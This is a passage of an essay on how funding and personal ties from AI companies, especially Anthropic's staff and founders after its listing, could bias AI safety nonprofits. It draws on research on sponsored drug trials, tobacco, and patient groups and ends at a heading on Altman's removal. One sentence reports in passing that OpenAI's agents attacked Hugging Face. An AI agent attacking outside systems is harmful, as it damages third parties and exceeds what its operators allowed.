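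Moore and colleagues then recruited 112 people to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. Half acted as buyers or sellers, and the other half as their agents. After giving their advice, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, so both groups' beliefs had apparently shifted towards what suited their side.

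The agents knew their role might have biased them, but they greatly underestimated the effect. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000 on average, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. This is a problem for any group that relies on its staff to notice when a tie is affecting them.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Those on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from a high or low price. In a third experiment, agents who had chatted with the person they represented did not differ clearly from agents who had never met them. These results suggest that acting on somebody's behalf can be enough to bias a person, but each experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, too few to show that money and friendship are harmless. Because the agents' job was openly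 partisan, the closest comparison in AI may be a person who defends a company in public and later has to assess it.

Unclear questions leave more room for this kind of bias. Management And Accounting Web summarises a 2002 article in which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that even a little ambiguity is enough to allow it, so stricter accounting standards alone would not solve the problem. Judgements about the risk from advanced AI are usually far more ambiguous than a company's accounts.

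### Meals for doctors

Drug companies often buy doctors lunch while promoting a product. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues compared US records of such payments with the prescriptions that nearly 280,000 doctors wrote under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of four drugs were more likely to prescribe that drug over others in its class. The odds were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

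This comparison cannot show that the meals caused the difference. Doctors who already like a drug may be more willing to hear about it, and sales staff may visit the doctors they expect to prescribe most. The economists Colleen Carey, Ethan Lieber and Sarah Miller addressed part of this problem by following the same doctors before and after a payment. They found that prescribing of the company's drugs rose modestly afterwards. Small gifts probably have some effect, but much of the larger gap between doctors probably comes from whom the companies choose to visit. The before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of gratitude from the effect of the sales pitch that came with the meal.

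### Company-sponsored drug trials

The largest body of evidence concerns medical research. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
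|---|---|---|
| Results showing that the product works | 1.27 times as likely (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as likely (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

If 60 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, the first row would imply that about 76 in 100 sponsored studies would too. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had too little data on the harms of products to tell whether sponsorship mattered there.

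Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives the treatment. But a company can influence a result in ways these checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative or not publishing. *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (National Academies, 2023) describes a workshop where Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said that seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published. In AI, too, a technically excellent evaluation can mislead if the company decides what to test and which results to release.

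Part of the gap could also arise without bias. Companies have reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work, and if they predict this well, their trials will succeed more often. We cannot tell from the review how much of the difference this explains, or separate the effect of pressure on scientists from that of a company's choice of scientists.

Partly independent funding may reduce bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry sponsorship. The results favoured the industry's product in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The two groups of trials may also differ in other ways, so an AI safety group shouldn't assume that adding a second donor would have a similar effect.

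### Tobacco companies and the choice of questions

The most striking figures come from tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of whether other people's smoke is harmful. Of the 31 reviews written by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. After adjusting for differences such as the quality of the reviews, the odds of finding no harm were about 88 times as high for authors with industry ties. The National Academies workshop summary reports this as "almost 90 times more likely", which confuses odds with probabilities. Reviews by authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely to find no harm (94% against 13%).

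Such a large gap does not show that money changed the authors' minds, because the industry looked for scientists who already doubted the danger. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024), the heads of the largest US tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 with the public relations executive John W. Hill, who had persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it. Their strategy was to give sceptics more money and attention so that the question would seem unsettled.

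Funders can also shape what a field learns by choosing the questions, even if they don't influence the answers. Five tobacco companies funded a body called the Center for Indoor Air Research. Bero told the workshop that the centre's many peer-reviewed projects examined, for example, whether carpets gave off harmful fumes or whether an office plant improved the air. None focused on second-hand smoke. The centre did fund studies of smoke, but these bypassed peer review and were for use in court cases.

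The food industry has shown a similar preference. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis which found that 40% of the research projects sponsored by food companies looked at lack of exercise and 10% at highly processed food. Exercise does affect health, and the individual projects may have been sound, but someone who read the whole literature could get the wrong idea of what matters most. An AI company could likewise pay for excellent work on how criminals misuse models while nobody pays for work on whether the company is building them too quickly.

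Public health officials once cooperated closely with tobacco companies. The US National Cancer Institute was trying to develop a less harmful cigarette and invited company representatives onto its planning committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* explains that officials assumed the companies wanted safer cigarettes, and believed that the companies had expertise the institute lacked and that a friendly approach would make them more willing to put the results into practice. Supporters of cooperation with AI companies give much the same reasons today.

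Internal documents later undermined this trust. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) describes a 1989 plan, written for a major tobacco company, showing that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling did not work. The companies promoted them anyway, to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. After researchers began publishing work on the documents in 1995, tobacco control moved away from partnership with the industry and began to treat ties to it as conflicts of interest.

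### Patient groups

Patient groups are probably the closest parallel to AI advocacy groups. They are nonprofits that support people with a particular disease and campaign on their behalf. Both they and drug companies want new treatments to reach patients, but their interests diverge over prices and over whether a particular drug is safe and effective enough to be worth using.

Patient-advocacy groups often have ties to the companies that make medical products. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 of the largest US groups. At least 83% took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, while one group stated that it took none. 36% had a current executive from one of these companies on their board, and only 12% had published a policy for handling conflicts between the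 organisation's own interests and its mission. The study did not measure what the groups said or did about policy, so it cannot show whether these ties biased them.

The leaders of such groups seldom report pressure from donors. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* (2017) describes a survey of 289 leaders, mostly of much smaller organisations. Two thirds of those who answered the funding question said their group received industry money, but only 8% of leaders perceived pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. Donors may rarely apply pressure, or the leaders may notice only a small part of their own bias, as the agents in the auditing experiments did.

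*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies of patient groups. Only four examined links between funding and what the groups said, and three of those compared industry-funded groups with groups that took no industry money.

| Issue | Groups with industry funding | Groups without it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger role for drug companies in informing European patients | 6 of 6 in favour | 0 of 5 in favour |
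| US guidelines to reduce harm from opioid painkillers | 4 of 9 in favour | 15 of 17 in favour |
| Information on the harms of breast cancer screening | 3.7 of 17 items covered, on average | 10 of 17 items covered, on average |

In the opioid comparison, the industry-funded groups got their money from companies that make opioids. The difference on breast cancer screening could be due to chance, since the study covered only 16 groups. The European groups with industry money disagreed with those without it on only part of the proposal. For example, 17% of the groups with industry money and 20% of those without it favoured allowing broadcast advertising.

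The fourth study found that 110 of 147 groups (75%) opposing a plan to cut US spending on expensive drugs had received industry money. This means little unless we know how many of the plan's supporters had received it too. The share is also lower than the 83% that McCoy and colleagues found among large groups in general.

All 26 studies looked at groups at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether a group changed its position after its first grant. Fabbri and colleagues warn that companies may have picked groups that already agreed with them. Companies do choose which groups to fund. The limbic's *Patient groups may be influenced by pharma funding* reports that Australian drug companies gave most of their $34.5 million to groups for conditions such as cancer, multiple sclerosis and arthritis, and that the biggest sponsors tended to have drugs for those conditions under consideration.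 Some patient groups have also opposed drug companies, as when HIV groups helped bring down the price of treatment.

Funding may have changed the groups' minds, or companies may have picked groups that already agreed with them. The difference matters less to a legislator, because the views she hears lean towards the companies either way. It matters much more to a group deciding whether to accept a grant. If the pattern arose mostly because companies picked groups that already agreed, the group may be able to take the money and keep its views, though it would still add to the imbalance in the field.

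### Whether disclosure helps

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this remedy in an experiment published in 2005. Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was too high, and the experimenters told only some of the guessers about that incentive.

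On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they were paid for accuracy, $20 when they had a hidden conflict of interest and $24 when the conflict was disclosed. The guessers partly discounted the advice when they knew of the conflict, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned people, or may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect.

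The advisers in the experiment were dealing with strangers and could not turn down the conflict of interest. This setting was unusual, and later work suggests that it matters.

- Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure made bias worse when investors could do nothing about it, but reduced it when they could penalise their advisers.
- Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict more often avoided it if they would have to disclose it.
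- Sah found in 2019 that disclosure led to less biased advice when it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put their clients first.

Safety groups' situation generally resembles that in these later experiments. They publish for many readers over many years, their critics can punish them, and they can refuse a grant. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help them than to make them worse, mainly by discouraging ties they would be embarrassed to report. But it does not make a biased report accurate, and readers may not know how much to discount the report. Disclosure also works poorly when optional. In the studies that Fabbri and colleagues combined, only 27% of patient groups with industry money said so on their websites. Disclosure rates in submissions to two US government agencies were 0% and 91%, apparently because the agencies had different requirements.

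### How far the comparison carries to AI

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in leading journals for authors' recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of all the articles disclosed any. Of the articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules appeared to cover. Ties were most common in research on why people share misinformation and least common in research on how the platforms themselves work. This resembles what happened with tobacco and food, although the researchers could not tell whether companies had changed scientists' interests or had supported scientists whose interests already suited them.

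*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Of the papers with company funding, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Citations measure attention, so this cannot show that company money biased any findings. The difference may also arise because companies fund better researchers. But greater attention to some papers is one way selection can skew a field.

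Undisclosed ties also occur in AI policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a paper on the subject by Bommasani and colleagues did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. These five included a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI firms.

Donors to AI safety groups differ in motive from the funders in most of these studies. Cigarette makers did not want anyone to discover that smoke was dangerous. Many Anthropic employees who give to safety groups fear AI and want the groups to find dangers, and some may even want them to criticise Anthropic. Tobacco companies' documents show that they planned to mislead people, and no similar documents from AI companies have been made public. Tobacco is therefore a poor guide to these donors' motives, but its history still shows how much a funder can achieve just by choosing what to fund.

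A shared goal is not a conflict of interest in itself. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, point out that everybody has beliefs and past experiences, and argue that money does something different, because it amplifies the views that suit the sponsor. On this view, a safety group should not worry merely because it agrees with a donor. It should ask whether the donor's money makes some of its conclusions costlier to reach than others. (A later section takes up formal tests for this.)

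Donors who share the group's fears could also bias it the other way. A group that depends on people who are very worried about AI has a reason to make its findings sound alarming, and the same motivated reasoning would lead it to recheck reassuring results. A group funded by worried employees of an AI company is likely to have both biases. It might exaggerate the danger from AI in general while being too lenient about the company its donors work for.

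The patient groups and the drug companies sincerely wanted many of the same things. Groups with industry money differed most clearly from those without it on proposals that affected the companies' own interests. A safety group and Anthropic are likely to agree about preventing biological attacks and to disagree about whether the company should slow down. If ties to AI companies make safety groups lenient in the same way, they will do little harm to a group's work on misuse and more to its work on the pace of development.

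## Donations from AI companies, their founders and their staff

Anthropic's listing has made money the most pressing tie between safety groups and AI companies. During 2027, thousands of Anthropic employees will become free to sell or give away most of their shares. How a gift affects a group's independence depends partly on whether the company, its founders, its employees or a pooled fund decided to make it. A pooled fund collects money from several donors and chooses the recipients for them.

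### Who chooses the recipients

Anthropic has the most control over gifts it makes itself. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists several, including $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs and $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits. According to Fortune (2026), at least 400 host organisations will also receive $10,000 each and free Claude credits. Anthropic benefits too, because the hosts get to know its product.

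In October 2026 the company announced the much larger Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to particular groups of people, but it may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. An independent charity would have its own board, with duties to the charity. Unless Anthropic gives the fund similar protection, a safety group that applies for a grant will be applying to the company it may have to criticise. Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

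The founders' gifts will legally be personal, but this makes little difference to a safety group because the founders also run the company. A founder can also give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast the founders' controlling vote (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

Anthropic's employees choose where their donations go, though the company influences how much they give. Shultz notes that it encourages new hires to commit some of their shares to charity. It also adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the added shares are class N shares. Anthropic states in its filing that these carry no votes except where the law requires them. A charity that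 holds them therefore gains money but almost no say in the company.

A pooled fund puts the most distance between the company and the recipient, because the fund's staff choose who gets the money. Coefficient Giving now runs such funds for AI safety, global health and other causes. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient Giving invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year, and that Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. But if a fund's donors mostly work at one company, its staff have a reason to keep them happy, and its recipients may not know whose money they have received.

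### The sums

The table values each source at the listing price of $83 a share. The employee figures are based on an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes and adjusted here to the same price.

| Source | Approximate value | When the shares can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Mid-November 2027 at the latest, with some eligible around May |
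| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $66 billion | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |

Both dates could come earlier, depending on when Anthropic reports its results. After that, the money may take years to reach working charities. Many employees put their shares in donor-advised funds, which let a donor give now and recommend the final recipients later. The law doesn't require these funds to pay out a minimum amount each year.

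The fund began with 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that the company expects roughly 20% of its shares to serve the "public good", counting the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme.

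The founders' pledge is the largest sum and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes the promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided on the recipients. Transformer put the pledge's value at about $38 billion in March 2026, Sataua at $79 billion in October, and Pollard at $112 billion at the listing. The figure rose because investors valued the company more highly, not because the founders promised a larger fraction.

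These sums are far larger than existing philanthropy of this kind. Since 2014, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion, or roughly $700 million a year, to all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. The founders' pledge is about 14 times that $8 billion. Most of the new money will probably go to causes other than AI. But if employees' pledges and the match keep their value, and donors spend 5% of them on AI safety over ten years, AI safety would receive about $330 million a year, nearly half of what Coefficient has directed to all causes in an average year.

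Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports an even larger projection. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Coefficient will probably be a smaller part of the field as a result, and Berger has said he does not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. But its influence could still grow if many of the new donors take its advice.

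### How donors could reshape the field without giving orders

Some effective altruists argue that money from these donors could weaken outside checks on Anthropic, even if all of them are sincere and none ever tells a group what to write. In their account, EA's way of ranking problems led people who feared AI to take jobs at AI companies, and those who joined Anthropic became rich. They now want to fund work on AI risk, and the groups they know best include some that assess Anthropic or campaign about it.

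An employee who believes that Anthropic does more good than harm will see the value of evaluations that inform its safety policy, technical research it can use, and moderate proposals for regulation. The same employee will think that a group that wants the company to stop is mistaken. If enough donors think this way, critical groups will grow more slowly than the rest, even if nobody intends it.

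Industrial selection of this kind can shrink critical groups' share of funding even while their budgets rise. If a critical group and a friendly one start with equal budgets, and the critical group's budget grows by 10% a year while the friendly group's grows by 30%, the critical group's share of their combined budget falls from 50% to 30% in five years.

One objection is that every community funds what it believes in, and that this is not corruption. Supporters of the argument reply that the donations do harm by limiting what a group can publish. If a group would collapse after reporting something that costs its donors money, it can no longer do part of its job, even while the company behaves well and there is nothing damaging to report.

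Another objection is that thousands of employees are unlikely to agree on where to give. Some dislike the revised RSP and may fund its critics. But the argument only requires them to lean the same way on average, and there is some evidence that they will. They hear similar views at work and own shares in the same company, and Anthropic hired many of them from one small community. Shultz quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees and found that when they discussed the listing, they most often talked about where to donate their shares. Transformer reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

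Donors may also find it hard to notice their mistakes. A charity that hands out bed nets can check whether fewer children die of malaria, but nobody can count the AI catastrophes a research group has prevented. Donors therefore rely on experts, many of whom work for AI companies or for groups that the companies' staff may fund.

The argument's supporters made predictions that people can check in about 2031:

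- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on frontier AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

They would accept that they were wrong if sources outside the industry supplied more than half of the field's money and safety groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. They also give several reasons why the outcome they fear might not happen. Governments are spending more on AI safety, through the British and American AI institutes and the enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Large foundations outside EA, such as Hewlett and MacArthur, have begun to fund work on AI. EA's funders may have good internal rules on conflicts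 of interest that outsiders have not seen.

Writing predictions down before the money arrives is useful, but these would not settle the question. They lack a baseline for how much of the field's money comes from Anthropic shares today. If those shares supplied 30% of the field's money and sources outside the industry supplied 45%, neither side's condition on funding would be met. It is also unclear how to classify Coefficient's money, since it came mainly from a Facebook fortune whose owners were early investors in Anthropic.

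A more serious difficulty is that critical groups might grow slowly because donors sincerely think a pause in AI development is a bad idea. A better test would follow the same donors over time, as economists did with doctors and their meals. If Anthropic's employees cut their gifts to groups that criticised Anthropic, but not to groups that criticised OpenAI just as harshly, loyalty to their employer would be the more likely explanation.

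### PauseAI US and Coefficient Giving

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of frontier AI, has already claimed to be a victim of this kind of selection. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient. The article includes no direct reply from Coefficient to the charge. Coefficient told Transformer only that it increasingly works with donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that it wants to move more money towards work that does a lot of good.

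Elmore's charge has some circumstantial support, since Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and Karnofsky works there. But Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna, they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. That removes their personal gain, although the nonprofit will still have more to spend if the shares rise.

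Coefficient may instead have turned PauseAI US down for an ordinary reason, such as doubting that protests for a pause would work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so Elmore's accusation is unproven. Grants from Coefficient to other groups that strongly oppose Anthropic would be good evidence against it.

### The case for taking the money

Work on AI risk has long had too few large donors. In October 2025 Coefficient published a post titled "AI safety and security need more funders". Transformer quotes Coefficient as admitting that it held "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asking others to correct its blind spots. A field with one dominant funder already has a problem with independence. Thousands of AI company employees could reduce that problem by deciding for themselves where to donate, but not, as Transformer points out, if they leave their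 decisions to Coefficient.

Employees can also disagree with their employers. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI staff broke with their leadership in their political donations and sided with a direct competitor. This is quite strong evidence that working for a company does not make people donate as its leaders would like. The political donations of Anthropic's staff are weaker evidence of independence. Transformer counted $401,250 from them to four candidates, including some who support AI safety regulation, but Anthropic also supports such regulation through its donations to the campaign group Public First Action. Its staff may therefore have given independently or out of loyalty.

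Unlike many philanthropists, these donors know the industry well. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of EA, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anybody.

If careful groups turn down these donations, the donors will probably give the money to less careful groups, which can then hire the best researchers and write the reports that officials read. A single group's refusal may therefore strengthen the selection effect it was meant to resist. This argument is strongest for technical research groups that seldom have to judge Anthropic. It is weaker for groups that assess the company, since people value these groups' reports largely because they trust the groups' independence.

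Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, and that OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Without such a grant, there might have been fewer qualified outsiders to call. But OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so the case does not show that people with Anthropic shares will pay for equally tough scrutiny of Anthropic.

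Taking the money can also damage a group's reputation, and refusing it offers only partial protection. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, says that the company's allies back organisations that warn about AI. The word "allies" can cover people who have never worked at Anthropic, so a group that refused every gift from Anthropic's staff but accepted a grant from Coefficient might get the same headline.

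### Reviewers who depend on the people they review

Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that major AI companies commission independent bodies to review their safety claims, and it requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote soon afterwards that many of the company's employees are socially part of the AI safety community. Transformer quotes him as saying that they "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Anthropic's staff may therefore most want to fund the groups that are best qualified to review the company.

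The rule's effect depends on what counts as a financial interest. If the term covers only shares and fees, a group that relies on donations from a company's employees could still qualify as a reviewer. That would largely defeat the rule's purpose, since a group that gets a third of its income from Anthropic's staff has nearly as much to lose as one that gets a third from Anthropic itself. But if any substantial reliance on staff donations disqualifies a group, few expert reviewers may be left.

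Even the narrow definition would cover some gifts, because many donors will give shares instead of cash. A group that keeps 100,000 donated shares owns $8.3 million of Anthropic at the listing price, and it loses money if its own report lowers the share price. The group can sell the shares at once, but its staff may still hope for more donations, and that hope alone may bias them. Most employees cannot give much until spring 2027, but a group that expects their gifts already has a reason not to annoy them.

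METR already refuses money from AI companies and their executives. A reviewer can only follow such a rule if somebody else pays for its work, so the requirement in the RSP will be hard to meet unless governments or donors outside the industry fund more reviewers.

### The risk of relying on one fortune

A group can also lose its funding without offending anyone. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which had given out more than $130 million by the middle of that year, much of it to EA groups. In November FTX collapsed within days. The fund's staff resigned, and many groups never received the money they had been promised. Some had to return grants they had already received. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several leading EA organisations, agreed to repay nearly $27 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected groups to apply for help, but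 its own assets had also shrunk because technology shares had fallen.

Anthropic has a real product and large revenues, so a sudden collapse of that kind is much less likely. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry failed, nobody would reclaim donations that came from honestly earned shares.

The donations still depend on a single share price. A pledge of 100,000 Anthropic shares was worth about $11.2 million when trading opened on 19 November and about $8.8 million at the close four days later. Having many employee donors instead of one doesn't protect against such a fall, because they all own shares in the same company. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative" of the value of the companies that build it.

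The connection has one advantage. If investors value AI companies most highly when the technology is advancing fastest, safety groups will have the most money when they need it most. But share prices can fall because of high interest rates or a serious accident with an AI model, and after an accident the groups' work would be more urgent. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

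### What a critical report could cost

Relying on donations from an AI company's staff could affect a safety group's decision to publish criticism of that company. For example, a group might get 40% of its budget from these donors and expect them to halve their gifts if it publishes a critical report. It would then expect to lose 20% of its budget (0.4 × 0.5) by publishing. If it had capped gifts from any one company's staff at 10% of its budget, the expected loss would be 5% (0.1 × 0.5).

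The cap has a cost of its own, which depends on whether other donors replace the money that the group turns away.

| | No cap | 10% cap, others fill the gap | 10% cap, nobody fills the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget before the report | $10 million | $10 million | $6.67 million |
| Gifts from the company's staff | $4 million | $1 million | $0.67 million |
| Loss if staff halve their gifts | $2 million | $0.5 million | $0.33 million |
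| Loss as a share of the budget | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Budget after the report | $8 million | $9.5 million | $6.33 million |

The group in the last column has $6 million from other donors and caps gifts from the company's staff at a tenth of its total funding. It has less money than the group without a cap, even after that group loses half of its staff gifts. A director who wanted only the largest budget would therefore reject the cap unless other donors could fill most of the gap.

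The reason to adopt the cap is that criticism would then put less of a group's funding at risk. If each researcher costs $200,000 a year, the director without a cap expects to lose ten jobs if she publishes the report. With the cap and full replacement, she expects to lose two or three, which she might manage by delaying some hiring. Her expectation can influence her even if none of the donors would have left.

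Gifts could fall by more or less than the assumed half. If employees decide separately, some may stop giving while others give more because they admire the group's honesty, so the loss could be small. If most of them follow the same adviser, one decision could end all $4 million in gifts, or 40% of the budget. A group estimating how much it depends on a company's staff should therefore count all gifts that come through one adviser or pooled fund as coming from a single donor.

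## Jobs, board seats, shares and personal relationships

Limiting donations doesn't affect the ties that a safety group's staff have to AI companies through jobs, shares, friendship and marriage. A group can gain a lot from these ties. Someone who has trained frontier models knows which tests a company could pass without being safe. Engineers are also more likely to listen to a former colleague than to a stranger. And a person inside the company can raise the group's concerns in meetings that outsiders never hear about.

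The harms are harder to see, because a tie can bias someone before they have received anything. Suppose a researcher at a nonprofit earns $150,000 a year and thinks there is a 20% chance that Anthropic will one day hire her. A commenter on Carlsmith's 2025 post put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. If publishing a harsh report would halve her chance, it would cost her an expected $40,000 a year (0.1 × $400,000). Few disclosure forms cover a job that someone only hopes to get. Some newcomers to EA suspect that many safety advocates avoid criticising possible future employers, but there is little evidence either way, since people rarely write down their hopes of being hired.

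Friendships and marriages are harder to deal with than shares, because a group cannot reasonably ask a researcher to give up a friend or a husband the way it can ask her to sell her shares.

### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

The earliest large case involved money, a board seat and personal relationships. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had proposed the partnership instead. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from the partnership than from anything the money would pay for.

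Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups working only on risk. It believed nobody could plan well for events a decade away, so it wanted to be close enough to react to them. It also hoped the partnership would make safety research more respectable and introduce it to leading researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", though it had earlier disagreed with them about whether distributing AI widely would make it safer.

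The announcement ended with a short list of relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI and DeepMind the organisations best suited to such a partnership, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had advised on that judgement. Many funders would have disclosed less, but Open Philanthropy did not say what it had done about the conflict of interest.

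When Open Philanthropy considered dependence, it thought mainly about grantees coming to depend on it. It was comfortable with the size of its grant to OpenAI partly because OpenAI had plenty of other money, but this also meant the grant gave Open Philanthropy little leverage. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously an endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

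One defender of the grant who read correspondence from the time and spoke to Karnofsky gives a less suspicious account. Young organisations often offer board seats to major backers, and Altman had invited Open Philanthropy to join but hadn't pressed the matter. Without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised outside investment somewhat sooner. If this is right, the grant did little to speed up AI, but the account also supports Hoffman's premise that the money mattered little to OpenAI.

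### What the board seat achieved

Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. The same defender says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another member of the movement remembers a researcher at Open Philanthropy saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that she could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement. This account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot check it.

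OpenAI adopted its charter and created its capped-profit subsidiary while Karnofsky was on its board, but the public record doesn't show how much he influenced either. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Directors usually have to keep board discussions private, so a funder that buys influence through a board seat may be unable to show others what its money achieved.

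The influence seems to have had limits. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 because they did not trust its leaders on safety, even though Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, was on the board. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year they founded a competitor.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

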